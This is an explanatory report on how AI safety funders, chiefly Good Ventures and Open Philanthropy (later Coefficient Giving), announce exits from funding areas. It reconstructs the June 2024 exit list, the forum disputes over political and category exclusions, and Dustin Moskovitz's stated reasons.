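# How AI safety funders announce that they are leaving an area

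## Who decides on AI safety grants, and what counts as an exit

AI safety work aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through misuse, accident or systems that escape human control. Companies and governments do some of it, but much of the field consists of non-profit research groups, training programmes and policy institutes that depend on donations. The largest donors are a couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune comes from Facebook, which Moskovitz co-founded. They give mainly through their foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of a separate organisation, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. An exit is a funder's decision to stop making grants in an area it has been funding. When a funder this large exits, groups working in that area may be unable to replace the money.

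### From recommendation to payment

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures, a foundation, and GiveWell, a non-profit that looks for outstanding charities in global health. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Good Ventures has said that it has no full-time staff and relies on recommendations from Open Philanthropy and GiveWell. In 2023 it funded $575 million of grants that Open Philanthropy had recommended and about $4 million of grants in other areas that interested the foundation.

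A grant normally starts with a programme officer, a specialist who runs the grantmaking in one area. The officer usually finds candidates through research and contacts, though some teams also run open calls for proposals. The officer then investigates the candidate and makes the case to colleagues. Coefficient Giving's *Our Grantmaking So Far* describes Open Philanthropy's rules of thumb for how convincing that case had to be. Senior staff were supposed to agree outright with about half of an officer's grants. Up to 40% could be grants that had not persuaded them but they could easily imagine supporting if they knew more. The last 10% was discretionary, with a much shorter approval process and some basic checks for risk to the organisation.

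Approval has become quicker since then, at least for AI. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reported that a typical grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up an institute, and staff approved $10 million for it 12 days after their first conversation about it.

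Internal approval does not release any money. The grantee first answers an email about logistics, which takes about an hour for a simple grant. For universities and grants abroad, settling the details may take a few weeks. Open Philanthropy told applicants that it then sends a formal recommendation to an outside funding partner, such as Good Ventures. The partner does its own legal checks and decides whether to pay. The recommendation does not legally guarantee payment.

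Good Ventures is the most important of these partners but not the only one. Coefficient Giving lists several bodies that award the grants it recommends: its own public charity and political advocacy arm, donor-advised funds (charitable accounts whose holders suggest where the money goes) and the Good Ventures Foundation. An application can therefore fail because the programme officer or a senior colleague dislikes the proposal, or because the owner of the money doesn't want to fund that kind of work at all. The applicant may not be able to tell which of these happened.

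### Why Good Ventures and its adviser can disagree

Tuna chairs both the foundation and its adviser, according to Coefficient Giving's *Cari Tuna*, and Moskovitz sits with her on the adviser's board. The couple also covered the adviser's running costs, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance* (2025). A disagreement is therefore less between two institutions than between what the research staff would recommend and what two donors want to do with their own money.

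For years that gap was hardly noticeable. At first, getting a grant approved meant emailing Tuna, and later the couple left many decisions to staff. Then they became more involved again. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2024), warned that some decisions staff would recently have made alone would now reflect input from Tuna and Moskovitz. "We're not a foundation," he wrote, adding that Open Philanthropy did not ultimately control the couple's money. He expected them to keep deferring to staff to an appropriate degree. He wrote this in March 2024, less than three months before Good Ventures announced that it was leaving several areas.

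Because Open Philanthropy is legally separate from Good Ventures, its staff can in principle still recommend grants to other donors in an area Good Ventures has left, though there may be no other donor with enough money. Open Philanthropy said it stayed independent largely because it had long wanted to work with many donors, and donors other than Good Ventures supplied roughly 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024. It also cautioned against picturing a single funder making decisions from the top, because each partner has its own preferences and limits. Good Ventures' decision to stop funding an area doesn't necessarily mean the staff think the work there is poor, so a grantee looking for new donors has good reason to find out whether they do.

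The name change in November 2025 did not alter this arrangement. Good Ventures kept its name and remained the main source of money. The forum post *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* said the organisation had "no plans to narrow the scope" of its giving. Its focus areas became funds that outside donors can support individually. It split its old programme for building the field of catastrophic risk reduction between two of these funds, but the team and its work stayed the same. Anyone comparing grant lists from before and after the change could mistake this reorganisation for a withdrawal.

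### How much of the money takes this route

Coefficient Giving accounted for $409 million, or 72%, of the about $566 million given to AI safety in 2025. The total is the sum of the rows in a table in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's funders that Manifund, a small grantmaking platform, last updated on 1 November 2026.

The exact percentage depends on which grants are counted, which is debatable. Manifund reached $409 million by adding the public grant lists of two funds, $324.3 million from the AI fund and $85 million from the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund. The second fund also supports work not specifically about AI, including the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Without that fund, the share falls to about 67%. However, the public lists are incomplete. Coefficient Giving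 put its 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $351 million, more than the total on the AI fund's list.

The total also omits what companies and governments spend, has no 2025 figure for the Astralis Foundation, a newer European funder, and counts some money twice when one funder gives through another. Manifund calls many of its numbers best guesses. A share of two thirds to three quarters seems a safe estimate for 2025. Manifund's forecasts for 2026 imply about 54%, because other donors are growing quickly, but those are plans and estimates rather than grants made.

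Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding is not quite the same as the share that comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) attributes more than $200 million of that to donors other than Good Ventures. Some of Moskovitz's money also now reaches AI safety by other routes. According to Manifund, he is funding $29 million of the 2026 main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, alongside $34 million from the investor Jaan Tallinn.

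A percentage for the whole field is also a poor guide to any one organisation's position. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), Jack Lewars, who advises large donors and acknowledges the conflict of interest, proposed a better test, which is whether another funder could become a grantee's majority funder if the main one left. He thinks the answer is often no, and that a single programme officer's decision can therefore determine whether a grantee survives. Single-funder dependence means that an organisation could not continue at its present size without one funder, and it can occur however many small donors the field has.

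### What counts as an exit

Grants end for many reasons, and the funder leaving the area is only one of them. Suppose a laboratory that studies the inner workings of AI models asks to renew its grant. The programme officer refuses because the results were weak, but renews the grants of two other laboratories that do similar work. This is not an exit, because the funder still supports the area and a stronger proposal might succeed next year.

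The same is true when a funder raises its standards. Open Philanthropy helped to buy Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford, when money for work on catastrophic risks looked abundant. After a major funder collapsed, Open Philanthropy raised its standard for such grants, and Berger conceded that the purchase would no longer have met it. Open Philanthropy asked the owner to sell the venue but kept funding the wider effort to build a community around these risks.

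When a funder exits an area, it stops accepting proposals there, however good they are. Good Ventures used the word "exit" in June 2024 for a handful of sub-causes that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. A sub-cause is part of a larger focus area, as insect welfare is part of farm animal welfare. An exit from a sub-cause can be hard to see from outside because the larger focus area stays on the funder's website.

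Neither a budget cut nor a handover to another organisation counts as an exit, though both can look like one. Open Philanthropy cut its support for GiveWell's recommended charities to $100 million a year, a large reduction, but those charities remained eligible. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving stopped taking applications from people who wanted money to move into AI safety careers. It passed the programme to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, with a grant to support it, so applicants could apply there instead.

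Scope narrowing is the broader term. It covers any reduction in what a funder will consider, so every exit is a scope narrowing, but so is a decision to stay out of an area that the funder had been exploring. Lead poisoning is a convenient example because Open Philanthropy later explained what had happened. It commissioned a report on the subject, published in 2021, then decided not to enter the area for the time being because GiveWell was already making grants there. Over the next two and a half years it made three lead-related grants. No programme closed and no grantee lost a renewal. The people affected were those who might have built an organisation on the expectation of funding, and such people are difficult to count. (Open Philanthropy reversed course, and Berger came to regard the delay as a mistake.)

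A category exclusion is a rule that bars grants to an organisation because some of its work falls in an excluded area, whatever the merit of the rest. If a funder leaves insect welfare, a research institute with nine people on AI policy and one on insect welfare loses the money for one post. If the funder also applies a category exclusion, the nine AI policy posts become ineligible too, even though the funder still pays for AI policy work elsewhere. A grantee reading an exit notice therefore needs to know whether it includes such a rule. Critics call the rule a blacklist. It gives the institute a reason unrelated to the quality of the work to drop the insect welfare post or move it into a separate organisation.

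An exit grant is a final grant meant to give an organisation time to find other money. It extends the organisation's runway, the number of months it can operate on the money it has and expects. If an institute spends $100,000 a month and the departing funder supplies $60,000 of that, an exit grant of $720,000 replaces the lost income for a year. After that, the institute still needs another source for the $60,000 a month. Bridge funding is money from a different donor to cover the gap, so the departing funder cannot guarantee it.

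Finally, a funder can fail. The FTX Future Fund, which drew on the fortune of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, had quickly become a major supporter of work on AI risk and pandemics when his exchange collapsed in late 2022. Grantees had planned around promised money that never arrived, and some faced demands to return money. The funding ended without anyone having judged their work or reconsidered the area. Nobody was left to write a careful notice or pay an exit grant, though Open Philanthropy helped some of the organisations. By contrast, the Long-Term Future Fund, a small grantmaker, closed in an orderly way in August 2026 with about $3.7 million left. Its managers set aside roughly $2.8 million, mostly for people who had already applied, and the rest for a successor fund.

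### Where these decisions become public

Private foundations do not have to announce that they have lost interest in an area. The clearest statements appear on funders' own websites, as the Good Ventures notice did, but funders also change these sites without saying so. Manifund recorded that the Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, had announced $20 million a year for AI safety. The fund does not seem to have provided the money, and the announcement is no longer on its site.

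Much of the detail comes out on the EA Forum, the effective altruism community's public discussion site, where many AI safety funders and grantees post news. The comments matter as much as the posts, because staff who announce a change often invite questions there, and their answers may settle points that the announcement left open.

Grant databases offer harder evidence, but with a delay. Open Philanthropy's database generally left out grants it advised for donors other than Good Ventures. Manifund now runs a wider database, which *Announcing Trace* introduced as a collection of AI safety grants from hundreds of funders, with guesses marked as estimates. But funders add grants months late and sometimes redate or reclassify them. Coefficient Giving's public total for one fund's 2025 grants fell from $97 million to $85 million in the two weeks before 1 October 2026. A few empty months in a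 database are therefore a reason to ask the funder whether it has left the area, but only weak evidence that it has.

Funders announce other decisions only to the people affected, in an email from a programme officer, and outsiders learn of them if a recipient quotes the email. Grantees' fundraising appeals are often more informative than anything from the funder, because an organisation asking for donations has to explain how much funding it has lost and when its money will run out. This report includes animal welfare groups because the 2024 decision also affected them and they published the figures.

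## Working out what is being left: the June 2024 announcement

Good Ventures announced its exits in June 2024, in a three-paragraph statement on its website. Alexander Berger shared it on the EA Forum on 14 June and added some points from Open Philanthropy's side. Together, the texts contain two percentages and the name of one area. Over the following months, readers worked out most of the list of areas being left from comments, emails and grantees' appeals for money, though the boundaries of several areas are still unclear.

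### The statement and the forum post

Good Ventures began by saying that it generally planned to keep increasing its grants in existing focus areas. However, it would exit "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. They accounted for less than 10% of any one focus area, and no whole programme would close. By default, Good Ventures would also not expand into new causes in the near term. It had already notified the "immediately affected grantees", and it apologised to them and said the decision did not reflect the value of their work.

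Good Ventures explained briefly that working in so many areas had stretched it too thin. It said the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff. It conceded that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities and hoped other donors would take on some of them.

Berger (2024), in *An update from Good Ventures*, quoted the sentence with the 5% figure and apologised to grantees for the surprise and for Open Philanthropy's failure to anticipate it better. He gave the only named example in either text, digital minds work, which is research on whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. Open Philanthropy's staff had been interested in exploring it, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it, and Berger asked donors who might fund it to get in touch. He said Good Ventures had no plans to exit an overall focus area in the near term, but he called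 such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially in work on catastrophic risks.

Berger also said that staff would now apply a higher bar to grants that could draw on Good Ventures' limited bandwidth, meaning its leaders' time, energy and attention. This affects more people than the exits do, because in the areas Good Ventures still funds, it applies to any proposal that staff expect to take up Tuna and Moskovitz's time or cause them trouble. Berger didn't say what makes a grant likely to do this, so applicants in those areas could not tell from the post whether the bar had risen for their own proposals.

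### What the percentages limit

Neither text gives the total that Good Ventures used to calculate its figure of less than 5%. If it used the $575 million of Open Philanthropy recommendations that it funded in 2023, the exits came to at most about $29 million a year and could have been far less. Good Ventures may instead have used another year's total, a planned budget or a total that included grants recommended by GiveWell.

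The effect of the 10% limit depends on how broadly Good Ventures defines a focus area. Grants of $4 million a year are 20% of a $20 million area but only 4% of a $100 million area that contains the smaller one. Good Ventures did not list the areas it had in mind.

Both figures describe the funder's budget, not the recipients' income. A sub-cause can receive 1% of a large foundation's money and still depend on that foundation for nearly all of its funding. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, posted on the EA Forum that November, Tremlett (2024) asked affected groups to describe their situation. Aaron Boddy of the Shrimp Welfare Project, which supplies equipment for stunning farmed shrimp before slaughter, replied that Open Philanthropy provided 80–90% of its funding.

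The percentages leave out areas that Good Ventures had never entered, because deciding not to fund a new area doesn't reduce current grantmaking. In the comments under the announcement, Berger said that some of the areas Good Ventures was "exiting (or not entering)" were on the AI side. He did not say how many of these it was exiting and how many it had never entered, so the 5% figure is a poor guide to how much AI-related work had lost its prospects of funding.

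An annual total for a focus area can also hide an exit. One reader worried that Good Ventures was taking money from animals to spend on AI. Berger replied that the farm animal welfare budget was not changing, and that money from the sub-causes Good Ventures was leaving would go to other farm animal work. The programme's total spending would therefore not have shown that shrimp and insect groups were losing their main funder.

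The 5% figure is also ambiguous if the policy barred whole organisations. If a research group received $1 million a year and spent $100,000 of it on an excluded subject, Good Ventures could have counted either sum.

### What was missing

The most obvious omission was a list of the sub-causes being dropped. Readers asked for one in the comments, and Tremlett noted in November that neither organisation had published it. Affected grantees already knew from their own emails, so other donors needed the list most. Berger had invited those donors to come forward, but, as one commenter pointed out, a donor who read his post would learn only about digital minds. That donor would not know that there was now a funding gap in wild animal or invertebrate welfare. Moskovitz said in the thread that he was withholding details of specific decisions because people would use them to attack him.

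Neither text gave a timetable. A commenter called Jason took Berger's apology for the surprise as a hint that the transition might be too quick. He compared it to mass layoffs. American employers have to give more notice for these than for a single dismissal, because many people with the same skills start looking for work at once. Groups that lose the same funder at the same time likewise have to approach the same few donors. How quickly each group lost its funding seems to have depended on when its grant ended. Boddy reported that the Shrimp Welfare Project's existing grant ran until the end of 2025, which left about eighteen months.

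Finally, Good Ventures didn't explain how it would treat an organisation with only part of its work in an excluded area. The word "sub-causes" suggests that it was dropping only those activities and would still judge the rest of the organisation's work on its merits. Several people later said the exclusions worked differently.

### Rebuilding the list

The evidence is better for some items on the list than for others. An item counts as confirmed if Good Ventures' owners or Open Philanthropy's staff acknowledged it in public, and as reported if a grantee described what happened to its own money. Anything passed on from unnamed people, or inferred from who got grants and who didn't, counts as hearsay, even if the person passing it on is well placed to know.

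Some of the best evidence is in the many comments Moskovitz wrote under Berger's post, but he has since deleted his account, so the forum displays them as anonymous. Aceso Under Glass' *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a set of notes to a podcast interview about the decision, warns that other anonymous comments in the thread are not his. The original thread usually shows which ones are, because people replied to him by name and Berger referred to what "Dustin notes below". Copies that omit names and the order of replies are much less useful.

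**Animals.** One commenter listed wild animal welfare, all invertebrate welfare including farmed shrimp, digital minds and gene editing, and thought this covered nearly everything on the animal side. Another asked for the source, and better evidence soon followed for most of the list. Moskovitz gave insect welfare as an example of work that had not convinced him, compared with work on chickens, cows or pigs, and said he would prefer that someone who felt strongly about it take over. In Tremlett's thread, Kieran Greig of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reported that Good Ventures had left both farmed invertebrates and wild animals. Funding in these areas had supported much of Rethink Priorities' work over the previous 18 months. Bob Fischer wrote that several scientists studying insect sentience and welfare had lost funding and that other donors had not yet replaced all of it.

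The evidence on wild animals comes from grantees. Greig named the area, and Tremlett noted that the Wild Animal Initiative, which promotes research on wild animal welfare, had described the effect on its own funding. When two organisations report the same thing about their own grants, it is hard to doubt them, even without a public statement from the funder.

**Digital minds.** Berger's post makes clear that Good Ventures would not enter this field. The decision may also have cost Rethink Priorities significant funding for research on digital sentience, according to Greig, who called his estimate speculative.

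**The rationality community.** This is a network of people interested in clear reasoning and the long-term risks of AI, many of whom meet through the website LessWrong. Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the site, became the decision's most persistent critic. He said he had received an email about the change, and he later included "rationality community building", his own label, in a list of excluded areas. Moskovitz confirmed the substance of this. In the original thread, he told Habryka that the community should look for funders who believed in its approach. Moskovitz no longer wanted to be responsible for it, even if supporting it seemed to do good on balance.

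Habryka's list also included human genetic engineering and reproductive technology. The earlier commenter mentioned "gene editing" but added that they did not know about gene editing for humans, so the two may have been describing different exclusions. Neither gave a source.

**Other AI-related work.** Habryka listed some subjects where Open Philanthropy had no active programme and where he guessed that most grants were now impossible. They included broad public communication about AI, unless it closely matched Open Philanthropy's goals, and research on cooperation between agents that cannot communicate. He also named macrostrategy, the study of which large-scale choices matter most for humanity's long-run future. His guess was at least partly right, since Berger named macrostrategy in October 2025 when he announced that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of work. There is no similar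 confirmation for the other two.

**Work with minors.** Jamie Harris, who runs a programme called Leaf, reported that Open Philanthropy had stopped funding community-building aimed at high-school students or other minors. Harris was answering Tremlett's question about Good Ventures but described this as Open Philanthropy's policy, so it may have been a separate decision.

| Area | Best evidence | Grade |
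|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | Berger named it as an area Good Ventures would not enter | Confirmed |
| Insects | Moskovitz used it as an example, and grantees described losses | Confirmed |
| Farmed shrimp | Rethink Priorities and the Shrimp Welfare Project | Reported by grantees |
| Wild animals | Rethink Priorities and the Wild Animal Initiative | Reported by grantees |
| Rationality community building | Moskovitz's replies to Habryka | Confirmed in substance |
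| Right-of-centre AI policy | A statement by Open Philanthropy staff, discussed below | Confirmed for "some kinds" only |
| Macrostrategy and futurism | Berger announced a partial reopening in 2025 | Confirmed afterwards, extent unknown |
| Community-building with minors | Leaf | Reported by a grantee, possibly a separate policy |
| Human genetic engineering and reproductive technology | Habryka's list | Hearsay |
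| Broad public communication about AI | Habryka's guess | Hearsay |
| Cooperation between agents that cannot communicate | Habryka's guess | Hearsay |

Guesses based on who lacks a grant deserve particular caution. Luke Muehlhauser, of Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team, wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024) that most of the explanations he had heard for particular rejections were wrong, and that staff often declined good work because another funder suited it better. Habryka had listed many people and organisations that he thought could no longer get money. One was the Alignment Research Center, a technical AI safety group, which he said no longer received Open Philanthropy funding because of a conflict of interest. Muehlhauser later replied that Open Philanthropy had funded the group before and would do so again, depending on factors such as how much more money it could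 use.

### The dispute over right-of-centre work

The most heated argument was about politics. Habryka had written that Open Philanthropy did not want to fund anything "even slightly right of center in any policy work". He attributed this to Moskovitz's involvement with the Democratic Party and warned that it would push AI policy groups away from conservatives. He labelled the comment speculation, though he was confident of the general trend. Austin Chen of Manifund reposted the comment in Tremlett's thread on 6 November 2024, the day after the US presidential election.

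Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, quoted the sentence the next day and replied, "This is false." He gave no example and did not say how he knew. He did not work for Good Ventures or Open Philanthropy, so this was not a denial from the funder. Habryka objected that a bare contradiction from a senior figure was of little use to anyone, and Chen asked for examples of right-of-centre policy work that Open Philanthropy had funded.

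Max Nadeau gave the counterexample of Civita, a Norwegian think tank that Open Philanthropy had cited as a way to build conservative support for foreign aid. Civita refutes Habryka's sentence if it is read literally, as covering any policy work anywhere. But Habryka had been talking about American party politics, and a grant for discussions with Norwegian lawmakers has little bearing on that. Another commenter pointed to grants for immigration policy at the Niskanen Center, which the commenter described as centrist, and to support in 2021 for a criminal justice centre at the American Conservative Union. The American Conservative Union is plainly right-of-centre, but that grant came three years before the exits and had nothing to do with AI. These grants show that Open Philanthropy had once been willing to work with conservatives, but Habryka could accept that without giving up his claim about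 2024.

Habryka then tried to test the claim against Open Philanthropy's published grants. He gave OpenAI's o1-preview model the list of 151 grants made since January 2024 and asked whether any had gone to a right-of-centre political organisation in the United States. It found none. Jeff Kaufman, another forum user, suggested asking the same question about the left, and the model picked out 11 grants worth about $6.4 million, or 4% of the total.

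The 11 entries do not support the apparent imbalance. They include two groups that campaign for more housing, a plant-based food association and efforts to increase Korean and Japanese spending on global health. Kaufman doubted that the housing campaign was particularly left-wing, and he thought the model had classified animal advocacy and global health as left-wing causes. Habryka agreed that the model's answer wasn't very good. None of the 11 was an AI policy grant. The list was also weak evidence because the public database would probably omit a grant to a conservative AI policy group if staff had sent the group to another donor.

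Habryka also narrowed his claim. He accepted that Open Philanthropy funded explicitly bipartisan work, such as Horizon, which places technology specialists in government, and that many of its staff wanted to fund more on the right. He now thought that Moskovitz's constraints prevented most of this, and that association with prominent Republicans, but not with Democrats, might put Horizon's funding at risk. No published evidence tests that prediction.

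The most useful evidence came from Muehlhauser at Open Philanthropy, who wrote on 14 November that almost all the work it funded in the US was nonpartisan or bipartisan. He considered AI policy work aimed at conservatives especially urgent and neglected, and said that his team regularly recommended right-of-centre opportunities to "several funders". Jason, who had earlier asked about the timetable, noticed that Muehlhauser had not mentioned Good Ventures there and asked whether the omission meant anything.

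Five days later Muehlhauser confirmed that he should. Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy "some time ago" that it did not think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said the boundaries were fuzzy and might shift, but fell far short of excluding everything even slightly right of centre. Someone asked which kinds he meant and got no answer.

So Robinson was right that the sentence he quoted was false, but it would have been wrong to conclude from his reply that there was no political restriction. Habryka was right that there was one, though he exaggerated it. Muehlhauser's reply is the best guide for a group planning conservative AI policy work. Some of that work was ineligible for Good Ventures money, and the group would have to ask which.

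Muehlhauser and Habryka still disagreed about whether this made much practical difference. Muehlhauser argued that it shouldn't, because millions of dollars, and perhaps tens of millions, were available from other donors. His team had searched for years and found only a few right-of-centre proposals good enough to recommend. Habryka thought that Muehlhauser rarely met the people who could do such work, partly because of earlier choices by the two funders. They could both be right, because if founders hear that the largest funder avoids conservative groups, some of them will never start one, and Muehlhauser's team would then see few good proposals.

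The two also disagreed about how much the other donors mattered. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and Muehlhauser replied that this was untrue, particularly for his own team. Open Philanthropy put other donors' share at roughly 15% for 2024, which supports Muehlhauser's view. But this figure doesn't directly test Habryka's estimate, because he wanted to discount grants that those donors would have made without Open Philanthropy's advice.

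### Evidence of a category exclusion

Habryka's more serious complaint was that the policy did not match the announcement. He argued that Good Ventures had gone beyond leaving some areas and had drawn up something closer to a blacklist of methods, associations and conclusions, which would amount to a category exclusion.

Moskovitz came close to agreeing. He said he had first tried "to take a scalpel to the problem" by judging individual grants, but his impressions when a grant was made did not predict well enough whether he would later regret it. He therefore considered "broad strokes" necessary. He couldn't know every grantee, and he felt responsible for all of them. Habryka thanked him for making the blacklist side of the policy clearer. Moskovitz never stated a rule, but his comments don't seem to describe a policy of dropping a few activities and judging everything else on its merits.

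The details come from Habryka alone. He said several Open Philanthropy staff had told him they could not really fund an organisation that worked in the excluded areas at all, with occasional exceptions if that work was only a small fraction of its activity. He was confident they would confirm this to anyone who asked. He had also heard of organisations that got strong hints that they might lose all their funding if they started work in such an area. This is hearsay, but it is specific and fits what Moskovitz wrote. It also fits Muehlhauser's reference to "organizations that GV recently exited", where the official statement had mentioned only sub-causes.

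The organisations that Habryka named are less convincing as examples. Lightcone does work that bears on AI safety, but building the rationality community is central to what it does, so it might also have lost its funding under an ordinary exit. Two others, SPARC and ESPR, run summer programmes for teenagers that combine rationality with other subjects, and the policy on minors that Harris described could have excluded them whatever they taught. Habryka also named AI safety and rationality groups in the Czech Republic, but did not say how much of their work was on each.

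Rethink Priorities would be a better test, because it works on many subjects and several of them were on the list. Greig described losses in invertebrate, wild animal and digital sentience research, but did not report that the organisation's other work had become ineligible. The rule may have been narrower than Habryka believed, or Rethink Priorities may have been one of the exceptions. Greig may also have mentioned only the losses because he was answering a question about lost funding.

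Moskovitz's own account makes it very likely that some form of category exclusion existed, but nobody has published the threshold. The institute imagined earlier, with nine people on AI policy and one on insect welfare, would have had to ask its programme officer whether a tenth of its staff counted as a small fraction.

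## Working out why the funder is leaving

A grantee that loses its funding needs to know why the funder left, because whether anything could bring the money back depends on the reason. Good Ventures explained its decision in a few sentences. Moskovitz added much more in the comments under Berger's post, then retracted part of it and complained that readers were reducing the rest to a worry about bad publicity.

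### The official reason

Good Ventures had taken on many new areas as it worked towards a "spend-down" rate of giving, a pace that would use up the fortune instead of preserving it. It said each area needed time and energy from its leaders that it had not properly allowed for. It now wanted fewer strategies, ones that those leaders felt "more bought in" on and had time for. It was not short of money. It also called the work it had expanded into unusually high-impact, and told grantees that the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work".

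The two claims are partly compatible, since a foundation can admire a project and still have nobody with the time to follow it. But being "bought in" is about belief rather than available time. If the leaders are more bought in on chickens than on insects, they have compared the two and judged insects the weaker area. The reassurance is believable as a comment on how well a grantee did its job, or on whether the work was worth doing, but it doesn't show that the leaders' opinion of the area played no part in the decision.

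One commenter asked why Good Ventures wouldn't simply admit that it was not convinced by some areas, and said that talk of limited capacity felt like a euphemism. Habryka guessed that Tuna and Moskovitz did not think the areas were valuable and that Open Philanthropy lacked the time to persuade them. He also guessed that they had strong opinions about work that could hurt their public reputation or was "weird" in a way that might cause them more trouble.

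Moskovitz rejected the guess about value, writing, "I generally believe they are all valuable (in expectation anyway)." "In expectation" means on average, allowing for the chance of failure. He called the guess about reputation and weirdness "basically right", and that answer caused most of the later argument.

When asked whether Open Philanthropy could still do what it thought most effective, Berger said that staff had always had to put their grants through a review and would disagree about how damaging the new limits were. But he confirmed that "this was a GV rather than OP decision", and that Good Ventures had not deferred to Open Philanthropy to weigh the pros and cons. Habryka said a staff survey would show that they expected a huge shift and expected to lose a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed with "non-trivial" but said "huge" was a judgement call.

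One anonymous commenter suspected, from private conversations, that some of Open Philanthropy's leaders also wanted to drop the areas. Nobody confirmed this, and Berger's account is better evidence. So the reasons probably lie mainly in the views of Tuna and Moskovitz. Of the two, Moskovitz explained his in public.

### Moskovitz's explanation in the comments

An old copy of his forum profile still shows several of the comments under Moskovitz's name.

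He mainly argued that grants took more from him than money. He wrote that capital had come to feel practically infinite, and that Good Ventures had assumed all its other inputs were infinite too. He named "energy, attention, stress, political influence" as more finite than capital. He hoped that a wider group of funders would share these burdens as well as the funding.

Moskovitz gave two examples. The couple's political work in the 2024 election year made him anxious about retribution, but he had conviction about it. He had less conviction about insect welfare. The sums were small, but he said that the number of small areas like this within farm animal welfare kept growing, that nearly every area took some of his energy, and that this was harder where he wasn't convinced. He had failed to foresee the problem while Good Ventures was expanding. "I deferred for a really long time, until it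 became too much," he wrote.

He came closest to stating a criterion when he said that the cuts had focused on "the intersection of low conviction + highest pain potential". An area had to have both to be cut. The political work stayed because he believed in it, even though it was painful. A small area he doubted might also have stayed if it had never caused any trouble. He did not define pain, except to say that it went beyond reputational risks.

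Some of the pain was about responsibility. Moskovitz thought rationalists made room for fringe opinions through their norm of "decoupling", judging a claim or a person's work separately from the person's other beliefs. He alluded to a recent forum post as a stark example. He told Habryka that he did not want to wake up and find that someone he loathed had been given a platform, "only to discover I paid for the platform". He couldn't choose the community's norms, he said, but "I can control whether I fuel it". He presented this as a matter of conscience. He had long accepted that he would not live up to Habryka's values, and "I'm only trying to get back into integrity with my own."

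Someone suggested that Good Ventures could distance itself from controversial grants by giving a lump sum to an independent body that would choose the grants itself. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, and his team had told him it was naive to think critics would accept the excuse. As an example, he described a 2019 Good Ventures grant to a group for unrelated work. In later years the group supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. Moskovitz said he had not voted for Boudin, but many people in the city came to associate him and his wife with Boudin and resented them for it, and a public clarification helped only a little.

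Habryka proposed that, for his own work, Moskovitz let Open Philanthropy's staff judge the grants and stop worrying about them. Moskovitz, who had found his own first impressions of grants unreliable, replied that he had disagreed with the outcomes "on too many occasions to trust by default". "Empirically, I don't sufficiently trust OPs judgement either," he added. This distrust helps explain the official reason, because a donor who trusts his advisers can fund many areas with little effort, and his attention runs short only if he feels he has to check their decisions.

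### What he took back

Moskovitz had agreed with Habryka's guess about reputation and weirdness, adding that the harm extended to the wider movement and its brand as well as the couple. He gave digital minds as an example, because he thought work on AI consciousness encouraged people to believe that AI safety was about machines waking up and turning on us, as in the *Terminator* films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways.

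Moskovitz later withdrew the comment, writing that readers had universally misunderstood what he thought he was affirming. Habryka's sentence had mentioned either harm to the couple's reputation or weirdness that might cause further problems, and Moskovitz had read the second part as covering more than reputation. Habryka's later comments convinced him that Habryka had meant only publicity, and he wrote, "I was wrong to affirm this". Habryka denied that he had meant only publicity.

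He said he had never meant to argue against digital minds work, and that he considered digital minds to be "within the circle of moral concern". But he still thought the work had downsides, and that a different funder would reduce them. He hoped for one who would also take on the intellectual work and the public communication, because he felt "more than fully occupied with AI Safety".

By then he was tired of the phrase "PR risk". He called it "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame", complained that people kept ignoring his other reasons, and asked them to quote him instead of paraphrasing. He said he would stop commenting, then apologised for getting frustrated. He also denied that the digital minds example was about reputation. This denial is only partly convincing. Misleading the public about AI risk is a different harm from making a donor look odd, but his original comment had used the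 word "brand".

In March 2025, Gooen (2020) used *Ozzie Gooen's Quick takes*, a running thread of short posts, to ask for more clarity about the relationship between Open Philanthropy and effective altruism. Moskovitz replied that the community was "often specifically alien to me and my values". He said that he could withhold money after the fact, though this would badly damage his standing in the community, but that he couldn't stop Sam Bankman-Fried from appearing on podcasts. Nor could he stop the one or two effective altruists who seemed to have joined DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting body, as it attacked the foreign aid agency USAID. He added that people on the social network Bluesky blamed effective altruists for the whole thing.

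Gooen inferred that this kind of criticism mattered to Moskovitz, which another user called "quite a stretch". Moskovitz answered later the same day that he would not discuss it further and did not plan to take part in the forum any more. His motives are hard to separate because his reply described both conduct he objected to and the blame he received for it.

### Habryka's account

Habryka made his case at greater length in a podcast interview released at the end of April 2025. His main claim, as Aceso Under Glass summarised it, was that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation between mid-2023 and early 2024, and that this tightly restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. On this account, a good project with little reputational risk might still be turned down unless the risk was obviously low, because staff did not have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

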